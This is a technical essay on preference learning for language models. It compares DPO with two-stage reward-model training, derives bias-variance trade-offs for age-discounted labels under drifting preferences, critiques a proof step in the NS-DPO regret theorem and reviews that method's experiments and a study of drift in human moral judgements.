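Shi and colleagues cite a finding that 4% to 8% of the weights are enough in a real reward model. With d = 1,000 and k = 50, k log d is about 345, so DPO needs roughly three times as many comparisons as the best sparse estimator. That estimator has to search over sets of features, which is infeasible at scale. The penalised version is practical, but its guarantee is worse than DPO's wherever the lower bound for DPO applies. At n = d², or one million comparisons, the guaranteed error is 0.019 for the penalised version and 0.001 for DPO. Ordinary reward-model training uses neither sparse version. With these values of d and k, and ignoring constants, the corresponding regret bounds separate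 the methods only between about one million and 2.9 million comparisons.

The experiments support the claim more directly. With 1,000 to 9,000 training comparisons, explicit reward models were more accurate than DPO's implicit reward, especially when data were scarce. The sparsity argument could explain this result, but so could other differences between a scalar output and a product of token probabilities.

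### The case for DPO

When both classes are rich enough, DPO and two-stage training share an optimum, and the misspecification argument no longer applies. However, *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) argues that the equivalence needs a further condition, without which π⋆ does not minimise the DPO loss. Full fine-tuning of a modern language model adjusts far more parameters than there are labels, so estimation error and poor coverage are more likely than a lack of capacity to explain a disappointing result.

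In two-stage training, the reinforcement learning stage can also go wrong even when the reward is correct. *DDO-RM* (2026) lists avoiding the variance and engineering complexity of online reinforcement learning among DPO's strengths. In Rafailov and colleagues' sentiment experiment, DPO reached a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence than PPO, even when PPO used the true reward. Shi and colleagues attribute DPO's success in the original experiments to a weak reward model, but that cannot explain this result.

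The theory barely covers such failures. Nika and colleagues bound the optimisation error and find that the reinforcement-learning stage converges very fast, with an error of order e^(−t)/τ after t steps. DPO's error shrinks like (1 − τ/n)^t, so at τ = 0.1 and n = 170,000 it takes 1.7 million steps to reduce the error by a factor of e. However, their reinforcement-learning stage uses exact gradients, averaged over every possible response. PPO has to estimate its gradients from a few sampled responses, which causes much of its instability.

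### Deciding for a particular model

A developer can check for misspecification without new labels by fitting DPO twice, once on the original data and once with the pairs reweighted, for instance so that each source of responses counts equally. If the class contains π⋆, the two fits approach the same policy as the data grow. In the three-response example, they would instead settle at τθ = −0.40 and 0.43. Noise can also make two fits of a flexible network differ, so a difference is evidence of misspecification only if it exceeds the variation between random seeds and between resampled datasets.

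To choose between DPO and the two-stage method, a developer would train an explicit reward model and a DPO policy from the same network and comparisons, have people label fresh pairs from the trained policies, and check whether the explicit or the implicit reward predicts those labels better. If the explicit reward is no better, the second stage, reinforcement learning, would not benefit from it. If it is better, the developer would run the second stage and compare the two policies on human-judged reward minus the KL penalty. If the two-stage policy still loses despite the better reward model, this suggests that the problem is in the reinforcement-learning stage.

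## Old and new preferences: the bias and variance of time weighting

If preferences change while a dataset is being collected, no single reward explains all the labels, so a policy class can fit the data badly even if it contains the optimal policy at every moment. Ordinary DPO fits a compromise between old and new preferences, weighting each period by its number of comparisons. Giving old comparisons less weight reduces the bias in estimating current preferences but leaves fewer labels to average out the noise.

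### Preferences with a date

The time-varying Bradley–Terry model adds a time step t to every record and lets the reward depend on it:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x, t) = σ(r(x, y₁, t) − r(x, y₂, t)).

Son and colleagues use this model for their discounted form of DPO. The data come from steps 1 to T − 1, and the goal is a good policy for the present step T. They assume that the reward is linear in fixed features, r(x, y, t) = θ_t·φ(x, y), and that only the weights θ_t change.

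Old labels are useless unless something limits how far θ_t can move. The usual limit is a drift budget P:

‖θ₂ − θ₁‖ + ‖θ₃ − θ₂‖ + … + ‖θ_T − θ_(T−1)‖ ≤ P.

The sum on the left is the path length. A drift of 0.01 per step over 100 steps has a path length of 1, and so does a single jump of size 1. Counting the changes instead would give 100 for the drift and 1 for the jump. Faury, Russac and colleagues (2021) prefer the path length for this reason in *Regret Bounds for Generalized Linear Bandits under Parameter Drift*. A method tuned to the number of changes discards data too quickly when the changes are many and small.

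The budget does not limit when preferences change, which is a weakness for offline learning. If preferences jump between step T − 1 and step T, no label reflects the new preferences, and no choice of weights helps. A bound on regret summed over many rounds can tolerate such a jump, since the jump affects only one round. A guarantee for a policy trained once, for step T, needs a limit on recent drift in addition to the budget.

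Son and colleagues apply the budget to the weights of the optimal policy, which move by 1/τ times as much as the reward weights. At τ = 0.1, a reward drift of 1 therefore requires a budget of 10.

### Four choices of weights

A time-weighted method multiplies each record's loss by a weight that depends on the record's age. The latest step, T − 1, has age 0.

- **Equal weights:** every comparison counts the same, as in ordinary DPO.
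- **Sliding window:** comparisons from the last w steps have weight 1 and older ones have weight 0.
- **Restarts:** the learner discards everything at fixed intervals and weights equally whatever has arrived since.
- **Age discounting:** a comparison of age a has weight γ^a, for some γ between 0 and 1.

For any weights w_i, the effective sample size is (Σ w_i)²/Σ w_i², the number of equally weighted comparisons that would average out label noise just as well.

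Restarts make most sense for a learner that runs continuously and has little memory. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Approach for Non-stationary Linear Bandits*, point out that a sliding window must store its last w records to remove them later, whereas a restarted least-squares fit needs only running totals. A discounted fit can also use running totals, by multiplying them by γ at each step. This saving in memory matters little for DPO, where the whole dataset is on disk and the logistic loss has no such totals.

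### A worked derivation for one reward gap

The trade-off can be derived for a single pair of responses under simple assumptions, though the result is not a published theorem. Labellers judge the pair m times at every step, and the history is long. Each label on its own would estimate the reward gap with variance s², which is 4 near a gap of zero by the earlier formula for a single pair. The true gap rises by δ per step.

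With age discounting, the estimate is approximately a weighted average of the gaps measured at each step. The weights γ^a sum to 1/(1 − γ) and their squares sum to 1/(1 − γ²). This gives

variance = (s²/m) · (1 − γ)²/(1 − γ²) = (s²/m) · (1 − γ)/(1 + γ),

effective sample size = m(1 + γ)/(1 − γ).

A label of age a is a + 1 steps behind the present, so it is out of date by (a + 1)δ. The weighted average of a + 1 is 1/(1 − γ), and the estimate therefore lags behind the true gap by

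bias = δ/(1 − γ).

When 1 − γ is small, the mean squared error is about s²(1 − γ)/(2m) + δ²/(1 − γ)². Setting the derivative to zero gives

1 − γ ≈ (4mδ²/s²)^(1/3).

At this value the variance is twice the squared bias, and the root-mean-square error is about 1.09 · (δs²/m)^(1/3). The table uses s² = 4, m = 20 and δ = 0.01.

| γ | Effective sample size | Standard deviation from label noise | Bias | Root-mean-square error |
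|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60 | 0.26 | 0.02 | 0.26 |
| 0.7 | 113 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| 0.87 (about the best) | 290 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| 0.95 | 780 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| 0.99 | 3,980 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 1.0 |

The last row assumes a history of several hundred steps. With only 100 steps, there are no very old labels to shift the estimate toward earlier preferences, and the bias at γ = 0.99 is 0.42.

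The best error does not depend on the number of steps. If preferences keep drifting at the same speed, collecting labels at the same rate for another year does not reduce the error, because the new labels only replace those that have gone out of date. Halving the error takes eight times as many comparisons per step. Since δ/m = P/n, where P is the total drift and n is the total number of comparisons, the error is of order (P·s²/n)^(1/3). It therefore falls as n^(−1/3), compared with n^(−1/2) for fixed preferences. This rate assumes that P stays the same while n grows.

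Suppose 170,000 comparisons of one pair are spread over 1,000 steps, during which the gap drifts by 1 in total. The best discount gives an effective sample size of about 6,000 and an error of 0.031. If preferences were fixed, the same comparisons would give an error of 0.005.

Large gaps require a longer memory because each label contains less information. At a gap of 5, s² is about 150. For m = 20 and δ = 0.01, the best 1 − γ falls from 0.126 to 0.038, so the memory 1/(1 − γ) grows from 8 steps to 27, and the error rises to 0.46.

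The linear formula for the bias holds only for small changes, because pooling old and new labels distorts a gap in the same way as pooling labels from people who disagree. An equal mix of labels from gaps of 0 and 5 gives a fitted gap of 1.1 rather than the average of 2.5.

### Drift and jumps

Under steady drift, a sliding window of (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) steps has the same variance and bias as a discount of γ. A window of w steps has variance s²/(mw) and an average lag of (w + 1)/2 steps, and substituting the window length gives the discount formulas. The best window in the example is therefore about as good as the best discount. The two methods behave differently when preferences jump.

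Suppose the gap changed by D and the last g steps of data were collected after the change. With discounting, the old labels have a share γ^g of the total weight, so the bias is Dγ^g. With a window, the bias is D(1 − g/w), which reaches zero after w steps. The next table compares the four schemes on 100 steps of data, with a jump of size 1 and the same s², m and δ as before. The figures for restarts are averages over the restart cycle.

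| Weights | Root-mean-square error under steady drift | Bias 5 steps after a jump | Bias 20 steps after a jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.51 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Window of 14 steps | 0.14 | 0.64 | 0 |
| Restart every 32 steps | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.09 |
| Discount of 0.87 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.06 |

Restarting is worse under steady drift, even at its best interval, because the estimate may be needed just after a restart, when there is hardly any data. Discounting reacts faster than the window at first, but the old preference keeps a small influence on the estimate.

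If the date of a jump is known, the best policy is to drop all data from before it and weight the rest equally. Twenty steps after the jump, with no other drift, this gives an error of 0.10, compared with 0.13 for the discount. Russac, Cappé and Garivier (2020), in *Algorithms for Non-Stationary Generalized Linear Bandits*, build their analysis on this fact. They count only abrupt changes, Γ in total, and prove their guarantees for times when the last change is far enough back that a window can lie wholly after it and so have no bias.

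### What preference learning borrows from bandits

Most of the theory of drifting parameters concerns linear bandits. In each of T rounds, the learner picks an action with feature vector x and observes a noisy reward with mean x·θ_t. Dynamic regret is the sum over rounds of the difference in mean reward between the best action under the current θ_t and the chosen action. In generalised linear bandits, the mean reward is a function of x·θ_t, such as σ(x·θ_t), so the theory also covers yes-or-no labels.

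Faury and colleagues fit such a model with age-discounted maximum likelihood and split its error in two, using a hypothetical noiseless fit that replaces each observed reward with its true average. The learning error is the distance between the actual fit and the noiseless one, and comes only from random labels. The tracking error is the distance between the noiseless fit and the present θ_t, and comes only from drift, apart from a small effect of regularisation. These errors extend the variance and bias of the worked derivation to d features, and Son and colleagues use both.

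Wang, Zhao and Zhou (2023), in *Revisiting Weighted Strategy for Non-stationary Parametric Bandits*, proved the best bound so far for plain discounting. Up to logarithms, the dynamic regret of their method is at most of order

P/(1 − γ)^(3/2) + d(1 − γ)^(1/2) · T.

The first term comes from drift and the second from noise. They balance at 1 − γ = √(P/(dT)), which gives a rate of d^(3/4) P^(1/4) T^(3/4) if P is at least d/T. The extended version, *Revisiting Weighted Strategy for Non-stationary Parametric Bandits and MDPs* (2026), proves the same rate more simply. Its analysis multiplies the noise in a record with weight w by √w, which is at most 1, so the standard inequality for unweighted data applies.

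The table compares this bound with those of Faury and colleagues. The last two columns set T = 10,000, P = 1 and d = 10, and leave out constants, logarithms and the factors that depend on the slope of the logistic function.

| Analysis | 1 − γ | Cumulative regret | Memory in rounds | Average regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faury and colleagues, orthogonal actions | (P/(dT))^(2/3) | d^(2/3) P^(1/3) T^(2/3) | 2,150 | 0.22 |
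| Faury and colleagues, any actions | (P/(√d·T))^(2/5) | d^(9/10) P^(1/5) T^(4/5) | 63 | 1.26 |
| Wang and colleagues, any actions | (P/(dT))^(1/2) | d^(3/4) P^(1/4) T^(3/4) | 316 | 0.56 |

The recommended memory differs by a factor of more than 30 for the same amount of drift. These values of γ balance terms in upper bounds, and a loose bias term results in old preferences being discounted too quickly. They are a poor guide to the γ that works best on a particular dataset.

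### The gap between T^(3/4) and T^(2/3)

Cheung and colleagues, who introduced the drifting linear bandit in 2019, proved that no method can guarantee regret below order d^(2/3) P^(1/3) T^(2/3). A rough argument for a single parameter gives the same powers of P and T. A learner needs about 1/Δ² noisy observations to detect a change of size Δ, so an adversary can change the parameter by about 1/√H every H rounds and make the learner lose about 1/√H per round. The path length P is then T/H^(3/2), so H = (T/P)^(2/3), and the total loss is T/√H = P^(1/3) T^(2/3).

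The worked derivation gives this rate. The bias per round is (P/T)/(1 − γ) and the noise is of order √(1 − γ). They balance at an error of order (P/T)^(1/3) per round, or P^(1/3) T^(2/3) over T rounds. The first papers on windows, discounts and restarts claimed the same rate for d features, but their proofs contained an error. Zhao and Zhang described the error and its repair in a 2021 technical note. Touati and Vincent, in *Efficient Learning in Non-Stationary Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2020), found the same repair independently and credit Peng Zhao with noticing the error first.

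The faulty step was to assume that the bias in the estimated weights is no larger than the drift that caused it. This is true with one parameter, where the estimate is an average of past values, but it can fail badly with several features. Suppose there is no label noise, all the old comparisons have a feature difference of (1, 0.1), all the new ones have (1, 0), and the first weight fell by 0.1 in between. The new comparisons determine the first weight exactly. The old ones show a reward gap that is 0.1 too high for the new first weight, and the fit can match that gap only by raising the second weight by 1, which is ten times the drift.

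Discounting does not help in this example, because the fit matches both groups of comparisons exactly for any positive weights. The bias is V⁻¹A times the drift, where A is the sum of vvᵀ over the old comparisons and V is the same sum over all comparisons. The eigenvalues of V⁻¹A lie between 0 and 1, but the matrix is not symmetric, so the bias can still be larger than the drift.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues repair the proof for restarts every H rounds by multiplying the drift term by √(dH). The bias per epoch then grows like H^(3/2) instead of H, and the best H gives regret of order T^(3/4). The factor (1 − γ)^(−3/2) in the bound of Wang and colleagues has the same origin. If every action involves only one feature, the problem splits into d problems with one parameter each, and the T^(2/3) rate returns. Cheung and colleagues added this orthogonality condition in a revision of their paper.

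Earlier proofs for logistic rewards made a further error by assuming that the fitted weights stay within the length limit that defines the smallest slope of σ. Drift can push the weights outside this limit, as the two-feature example suggests, and it often did in simulations by Faury and colleagues. They corrected for this by projecting the weights back inside the limit, using a rather complicated optimisation that Wang and colleagues later simplified.

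Other algorithms have since closed much of the gap. In 2021, Wei and Luo achieved regret of order T^(2/3) without knowing P, for a fixed set of actions. Their method runs copies of a standard algorithm over different durations, on a randomised schedule, and restarts when they reveal a change. When there are Γ abrupt changes, its regret is also at most of order d√(ΓT). If the changes are few and large, detecting them gives a smaller regret bound than forgetting at a constant rate. With Γ = 10 and T = 10,000, √(ΓT) is 316, whereas the Γ^(1/3) T^(2/3) of Russac and colleagues, which they describe as optimal up to logarithms, is 1,000.

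A fixed set of actions is a poor model of text, where every prompt has its own responses. Wang and colleagues said it was unclear whether the optimal rate was possible when the set changes. In *Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Linear Bandits via Misspecification Reductions* (July 2026), Hu, Yao and colleagues showed that the optimal dependence on T and P is possible if P is known. They divide time into blocks of H rounds and treat the drift within a block as misspecification of a fixed reward. Ignoring factors of d, an algorithm that tolerates misspecification of size ε has regret of about √H + Hε on each block. Since ε is at most proportional to the drift within the block, the total regret over all T/H blocks is about T/√H + HP, and setting H = (T/P)^(2/3) gives the optimal rate.

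None of these algorithms transfers directly to offline preference data, because they rely on choosing their own actions, but the offline case may be easier in one respect. If prompts and responses come from the same distribution at every step, with enough comparisons per step, the matrices for old and new data are proportional. The bias is then a weighted average of past changes in every direction, at least for small drifts, and the one-parameter formulas apply. The problem in the two-feature example arises only if the mix of comparisons changes over time. A bandit learner changes the mix by following its estimates, and the mix in a preference dataset can also change when its owners add new kinds of prompts or responses from a newer model.

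### Smoothing results for the dynamic Bradley–Terry model

Statisticians studied comparison data that drifts over time, mainly to rank sports teams, before anyone applied it to language models. *Nonparametric Estimation in the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model* (Bong, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives each item a score that can change over time. To estimate the scores at time t, it weights every result by how close it is to t, using a smooth kernel that covers both earlier and later results, and then fits an ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

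Their analysis replaces the drift budget with a stronger assumption, that each winning probability changes at a bounded speed. This rules out jumps, even at the last moment, so it supports a guarantee at every point in time, which a budget on total change cannot. If each pair among K items meets k times, spread evenly, the error is of order (log K/(Kk))^(1/3), compared with (log K/(Kk))^(1/2) when scores are fixed. The exponents match the worked derivation, but the constants are large. The bound multiplies the smoothing width by at least 48, up to another constant, and holds only when the result is below 1/3.

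The paper also establishes when an estimate exists. In a Bradley–Terry model with separate scores, the fit is finite only if, for every split of the items into two groups, some member of each group has beaten some member of the other. A single round of American football, with 16 games among 32 teams, can never satisfy this condition. Bong and colleagues show that the condition only has to hold for the weighted results pooled across rounds. Age discounting and kernels that never reach zero give every recorded result some weight, whereas a sliding window can drop the one defeat that kept an item's score finite.

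A finite estimate may still be bad. Suppose γ is 0.87 and a response's only defeat happened 50 steps ago, so the defeat has a weight of 0.0009. If the recent wins have a total weight of 5, the estimated gap is log(5/0.0009), or about 8.6, and it depends almost entirely on one old label. Discounting old data worsens coverage in this way whenever some responses appear only in the older part of a dataset.

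### Choosing γ when the drift is unknown

All the formulas for the best γ require the amount of drift, which nobody knows in advance. The worked derivation suggests that a rough guess is good enough for many purposes, and that a high guess is safer than a low one. If 1 − γ is k times too large, the variance grows by a factor of k, and if it is k times too small, the bias grows by a factor of k. For k = 4, the root-mean-square error is 1.6 times the optimum when the learner forgets too fast and 2.3 times when it forgets too slowly. Because the best 1 − γ scales as δ^(2/3), it is off by a factor of 4 only when the speed of drift is misjudged by a factor of 8.

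Bandit learners can find γ by trial. Faury and colleagues use a grid of discount factors in which 1 − γ doubles from one to the next. A master algorithm chooses one for each block of rounds based on the rewards from earlier choices. With orthogonal actions, this achieves the optimal rate without knowledge of P as long as P is at least T^(1/4)/√d. The guarantee is for very long horizons. With T = 10,000, d = 10 and weights of length at most 1, the method produces 42 discount factors but only 10 blocks in which to try them. Wang and colleagues leave open how to adapt γ continuously during learning, because each round brings only one new observation.

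An offline learner cannot earn rewards by trial, but it can choose γ by testing its forecasts. For each candidate γ, it trains on the comparisons up to some past step, measures the log-loss on the next step's labels, and repeats this for later steps. The test must run forwards in time because the present step has no later labels to learn from. Bong and colleagues choose their smoothing width by leave-one-out validation, which suits their purpose of estimating the whole history. Most left-out results have data on both sides, and under steady drift the errors from earlier and later labels cancel. This cancellation is not possible at the present step, so a width chosen this way would tend to be too large.

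Log-loss is also insensitive to improvements in the ranking. In a simulation of 50 teams over 50 time steps, Bong and colleagues found that smoothing over time reduced the average error in a team's rank from 3.75 places to 2.29. The leave-one-out log-loss fell only from 0.56 to 0.55, and the share of wrong predictions stayed at 37%.

The worked example shows roughly how many labels a forward test needs. Near a gap of zero, an error of e in the estimated gap raises the expected log-loss by about e²/8. Between γ = 0.87 and γ = 0.5, the expected difference is 0.006 per label, while the random variation is about 0.1 per label, so separating the two by two standard errors takes roughly 1,100 held-out labels, or 55 steps of data. With a long history, about 60 labels are enough to separate γ = 0.87 from γ = 0.99. A forward test can therefore detect a learner that hardly forgets, which is the most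 harmful mistake, but it will seldom distinguish the best γ from nearby values.

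## A discounted form of DPO: its theorem and its tests

Age discounting takes only a small change to DPO. Son and colleagues multiply the loss on each comparison by γ to the power of its age, which gives

L(θ) = −(1/n) Σ_i γ^(T−1−t_i) · log σ(h_i(θ)).

Here t_i is the step at which someone judged pair i, and h_i is the implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. The method is called non-stationary DPO (NS-DPO). At γ = 1 it is ordinary DPO. At γ = 0.95 a comparison loses half its weight in about 14 steps, and a dataset spread evenly over 100 steps has an effective sample size of 39% of its actual size.

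The derivation is the same as DPO's, applied to the reward at the present step T. It assumes that the prompts and the reference policy stay the same over time and only preferences change. Implementing it requires one extra factor in the loss and a date for every label in the dataset.

### What the theorem assumes

The regret bound is for log-linear policies and rests on five assumptions.

1. The weights and the feature vectors have bounded length.
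2. At every step, the policy class contains the optimal policy, whose weights sum to zero.
3. The total change in the optimal weights, from step 1 to step T, is at most a known drift budget P.
4. The reference policy's responses vary in every feature direction.
5. Every step from 1 to T − 1 has at least a fixed minimum and at most a fixed maximum number of comparisons.

The fourth assumption makes the coverage coefficient C finite. C is a feature coefficient for the worst policy in the class, so the guarantee needs all-policy coverage. Son and colleagues set C equal to the largest eigenvalue of one covariance matrix divided by the smallest eigenvalue of another, but in general this ratio is only an upper bound on C.

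The fifth assumption makes n proportional to T, so the dataset can grow only by covering a longer history. With P fixed, a longer history also means slower drift on average. The theorem therefore does not cover a developer who buys more labels per month while opinions keep drifting at the same rate.

### From two errors to a regret bound

The proof compares the fitted weights with the current optimal weights θ_T. Son and colleagues split the difference into learning error and tracking error, and they project the fitted weights back inside the length limit, as Faury and colleagues did for bandits.

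A standard inequality for sums of random vectors gives a bound of order √((d + log(1/δ))/n) on the learning error. The proof bounds the tracking error by expanding the difference between old and present weights into the sum of the changes in between. A change at step t affects only the comparisons made up to that step, and discounting gives old comparisons little weight, so changes from long ago add little to the error.

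A last step, taken from Chowdhury and colleagues, turns the error in the weights into regret. If every step has the same number of comparisons, and constants and the feature length are left out, the result is

Regret ≤ r_max · √( C·T(1−γ)/(1 − γ^(T−1)) ) · [ √λ·B + √((d + log(1/δ))/n)/(τμ) + P·√(d/n)/(μT(1−γ)^(3/2)) ].

Here r_max is the largest reward, B the limit on the length of the weights and μ the smallest slope of the logistic function. The regularisation λ is of order d/n. The third term in the square brackets is the tracking error. Son and colleagues set

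γ = 1 − √(P/(dT)),

the value that balances the errors in the bandit analysis of Wang and colleagues, and state a regret of order d · P^(1/2) · n^(−1/4), up to logarithms.

### Why the exponent is a quarter

The weights of all comparisons add up to about m/(1 − γ), where m is the number of comparisons per step. With the recommended γ, this sum is √(mdn/P), so the effective amount of data grows like √n. The error from random labels is inversely proportional to the square root of that amount, so it shrinks like n^(−1/4).

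With d = 8, P = π and 20 comparisons per step, the recommended γ for 100 steps is 0.938, and the 2,000 comparisons have a total weight of about 320. For 10,000 steps, γ is 0.994 and the 200,000 comparisons have a total weight of about 3,200. A hundred times as much data therefore has ten times the total weight and reduces the noise by a factor of only 3.2.

The stated rate is looser than the bound it summarises. Substituting γ gives d^(1/4) P^(1/4) n^(−1/4) for the learning error term and d · P^(1/2) · n^(−1/2) for the tracking error term. Son and colleagues merge the two by taking the larger power of each quantity. With d = 100, P = 1 and n = 170,000, the separate terms are 0.16 and 0.24, while the merged rate is 4.9. The merged rate also gives zero regret at P = 0, which cannot be right because labels are noisy even when preferences are fixed.

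### Drift that leaves no trace

The theorem has a more serious problem. This objection comes from checking the proof, not from a published critique. Son and colleagues published the method at ICML in 2025, and there appears to be no correction or reply on this point.

The drift budget allows all of the drift to happen after the last label, between steps T − 1 and T. Suppose a prompt has three responses, A, B and C, with features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). The reference policy gives them equal probability, and τ = 1. Up to step T − 1 the optimal weights are (0, 0), so each label is equally likely to favour either response in the pair. At step T the optimal weights become either (1, −1) or (−1, 1).

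The change has length √2, so a budget of 1.5 allows it, and the other four assumptions hold too. If the new weights are (1, −1), the rewards of A, B and C are 1, −1 and 0, and the optimal policy has an expected reward of 0.575. If they are (−1, 1), A and B swap roles. A learner that gives A probability a and B probability b earns a − b in one case and b − a in the other. One of these is zero or less, so the learner's regret in that case is at least 0.575.

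The labels have the same distribution in both cases, so no method can tell them apart. However large n is, any method therefore has a regret of 0.575 or more in at least one of them, with probability at least one half. This contradicts the theorem, under which regret shrinks towards zero with 90% probability at δ = 0.05.

The problem remains even if the budget leaves out the final change. If preferences jumped five steps before the present and each step has 20 labels, only 100 labels reflect the new preference, however long the history is. NS-DPO does worse than those 100 labels would allow, because the recommended γ moves towards 1 as the history grows. With 10,000 steps, d = 8 and P = π, the last five steps hold 3% of the total weight, so the fitted policy mostly follows the old preference.

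### The step that fails

The error is in equation 63 of the appendix. Before that, the proof bounds the tracking error by a weighted sum of the changes, where the change from step t to t + 1 has a weight of roughly γ^((T−1−t)/2) · √(d/(n(1−γ))), ignoring constants. This weighting is sensible because the most recent change affects every label and is not discounted.

The proof then writes each weight as an average of T identical copies. Equation 63 replaces the copies by a smaller-looking sum, and in effect claims that

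T · γ^((T−1)/2) ≤ 2 · [ γ^(t/2) + γ^((t+1)/2) + … + γ^((T−1)/2) ].

The inequality holds for changes in the first half of the history, because the right side has at least T/2 terms, none smaller than γ^((T−1)/2). For the last change, t = T − 1, the right side has one term, and the inequality requires T ≤ 2. With T = 101 and γ = 0.938, it fails for each of the last 30 changes, and for the last one the left side is about 50 times the right. The inequality might still hold on average over all t, but the next steps of the proof multiply each term by the size of its change, so a surplus at early t cannot make up for a deficit at late t.

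Without equation 63, the worst-case tracking error is of order P · √(d/(n(1−γ))). Multiplying this by the factor √(T(1−γ)) in front of the bracket gives a regret of order √d · P, which does not fall as n grows. This agrees with the three-response example.

Either of two changes would repair the claim. One is to limit the drift at each step to about P/T. The weights of the changes then form a geometric series, which makes the printed tracking term correct. The limit only needs to hold over the last few multiples of 1/(1 − γ) steps, since older changes have little weight. The theorem could then have a better rate, because setting 1 − γ to (P/T)^(2/3) makes the two errors equal and gives a regret of order √d · (P/n)^(1/3). The earlier derivation for a single reward gap has the same exponent.

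The other is to average regret over time, which suits only a developer who retrains at every step. Each jump then raises regret for only about 1/(1 − γ) steps, so the average regret has the printed form even if the jumps are large. A sum over target steps like the one in equation 63 is natural in that setting, and bandit theory uses it there.

The proof also has a smaller gap. It needs the discounted covariance matrix of the sample to be close to its expected value. At the recommended γ, the smallest eigenvalue and the permitted sampling error both shrink like n^(−1/2), so a longer history does not help, and the condition holds only if P · log(d/δ) is small enough relative to the number of comparisons per step. This gap looks easy to close, because discounting also reduces the sampling error, which the inequality in the proof does not account for.

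### A simulation with eight features

Son and colleagues first tested NS-DPO on a problem that satisfies most of the assumptions. It has random prompts, 16 possible responses, 8 features and 100 steps with 20 comparisons each. The true weights stay fixed for 33 steps, rotate through a quarter circle over the next 33 and then stay fixed. The path length of the weights is π. The test uses 100 pairs at step 101, and the results are averages over ten random seeds.

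NS-DPO and a sliding window both clearly beat ordinary DPO. The best window, 33 steps long, reached about the same final accuracy as NS-DPO but took more training steps. NS-DPO stayed above 80% accuracy for every γ from 0.5 to 0.97, a range that includes the formula's value of 0.938.

The range is wide, with an effective sample size of about 60 comparisons at γ = 0.5 and 1,200 at γ = 0.97. This is partly because preferences were constant for the last 35 steps of the data, so a learner that forgets quickly still had hundreds of labels with no drift in them. At γ = 0.9, labels from before that period carry less than 3% of the weight.

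The final preference is also very simple. The features are built so that, with the final weights, the lower-numbered response has the higher reward for every prompt. The rewards are mostly close together, so even the true reward would agree with only about 60% of Bradley–Terry labels. Accuracies above 80% are therefore possible only if the test scores each pair by its true order, and such a test ignores errors in the size of the reward gaps.

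The simulation does not test the theorem's weak point, because all the drift happens at least 35 steps before the present, where equation 63 holds. It also cannot check the size of the bound, because the reward gap between two responses can reach 60 under the initial weights, so 1/μ is at least 10²⁶.

### Language models with simulated drift

The other tests used Llama-2-7B-chat, fine-tuned with a small adapter (LoRA) at τ = 0.1. No public preference dataset with known drift was available, so Son and colleagues made three.

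| Source of prompts | Simulated drift | Training pairs | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalOpinionQA, a survey of opinions by country | gradual, from US answers to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones | 10,000 | 0.95 |
| UltraFeedback | sudden, from one reward model's labels to another's at step 51, 66 or 81 | 10,000 | 0.95 |
| Anthropic's dialogue data, harmlessness part | from a helpfulness score to a safety score, sudden or gradual | 15,000 | set from the change point when sudden |

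On the opinion data, NS-DPO had a reward accuracy above 60%, compared with around 55% for DPO and IPO. Son and colleagues kept only answers whose shares in the two countries differed by at least 0.2, which makes the drift stronger than in the survey as a whole. Adding the date to the prompt in ordinary DPO made no significant difference. That method could in principle learn how preferences depend on the date, but the test date, step 101, never appears in training.

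In the UltraFeedback test, Son and colleagues varied the share of training pairs on which the two reward models disagree, from 50% to 100%. NS-DPO stayed above 50% accuracy throughout. Its lead over the other methods reached about 20 percentage points when the disagreement was large and the change came late. NS-DPO and DPO did about equally well when the models disagreed on 70% of pairs or fewer, and also on data without drift.

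The weights explain most of this. The latest change tested comes at step 81, which leaves 20 steps, so only 20% of the labels are new. Ordinary DPO is then trained on four old labels for every new one, and if the reward models disagree on every pair, it learns the wrong order. At γ = 0.95, NS-DPO gives the new labels 65% of the weight. They would lose that majority if the change came fewer than 14 steps before the end, and NS-DPO would then tend to learn the old order too.

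For sudden changes in the dialogue data, Son and colleagues set γ = 1 − log(100)/(100 − t_c), where t_c is the step of the change. This gives 0.91 for a change at step 51 and 0.76 for one at step 81, so labels from before the change have a weight of at most about 1%. Setting γ this way requires knowing when preferences changed. The obvious comparison is then ordinary DPO trained only on labels from after the change, but the language-model tests include neither this nor a sliding window.

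Under gradual drift in the dialogue data, NS-DPO beat DPO by more than ten points, and the margin depended on γ. The printed schedule swaps the helpfulness and safety scores in the middle third, which is probably a misprint. As printed, preferences would jump to safety, drift back to helpfulness and jump to safety again.

These tests measure only reward accuracy, not what the trained models write. This omission matters more than usual because Son and colleagues fine-tuned the reference policy on the preferred response of every pair, with no discount for age. A KL penalty towards this policy pulls the trained model back towards old preferences, but reward accuracy doesn't capture that pull because it depends only on log-ratios to the reference policy.

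### Do people's answers drift?

All of this drift is artificial. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) studied how real people's judgements change by asking members of the public which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each patient's profile listed eight features, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependents and past violent crimes. Participants completed up to five sessions of 60 comparisons each, about two days apart on average. The same six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the patients and features in a new order each time.

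Of the 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions. On the repeated comparisons, they departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. Answers were most stable on the easiest comparisons, where seven of the eight features favoured the same patient.

These percentages alone do not show that preferences drift. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a person with a fixed preference picks the patient they prefer less 6% of the time when the reward gap is 2.75, and 20% of the time when it is 1.4. The model also predicts less stable answers for close comparisons. Only a difference that grows with time suggests drift, and the repeats within a session give a baseline for noise.

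Keswani and colleagues looked for such growth by fitting a logistic model to each person's answers in each session. The models from two sessions agreed less when the sessions were further apart, but the correlation was weak (−0.12). They then split people at the median on the stability of their answers and of their fitted models.

| Answers to repeated comparisons | Fitted models | People | Pattern over the sessions |
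|---|---|---|---|
| stable | stable | 147 | rely on fewer features over time |
| stable | unstable | 49 | the same, from a more complex start |
| unstable | stable | 55 | use many features throughout |
| unstable | unstable | 153 | use many features, with shifting importance |

Some of the instability in the models must be estimation error, since each model has eight features and is fitted to only 60 noisy answers. People who answer more erratically get more erratic models, which may explain the correlation of 0.65 between the two kinds of stability. The measure of shifting importance adds up squared changes from session to session, so it can never fall.

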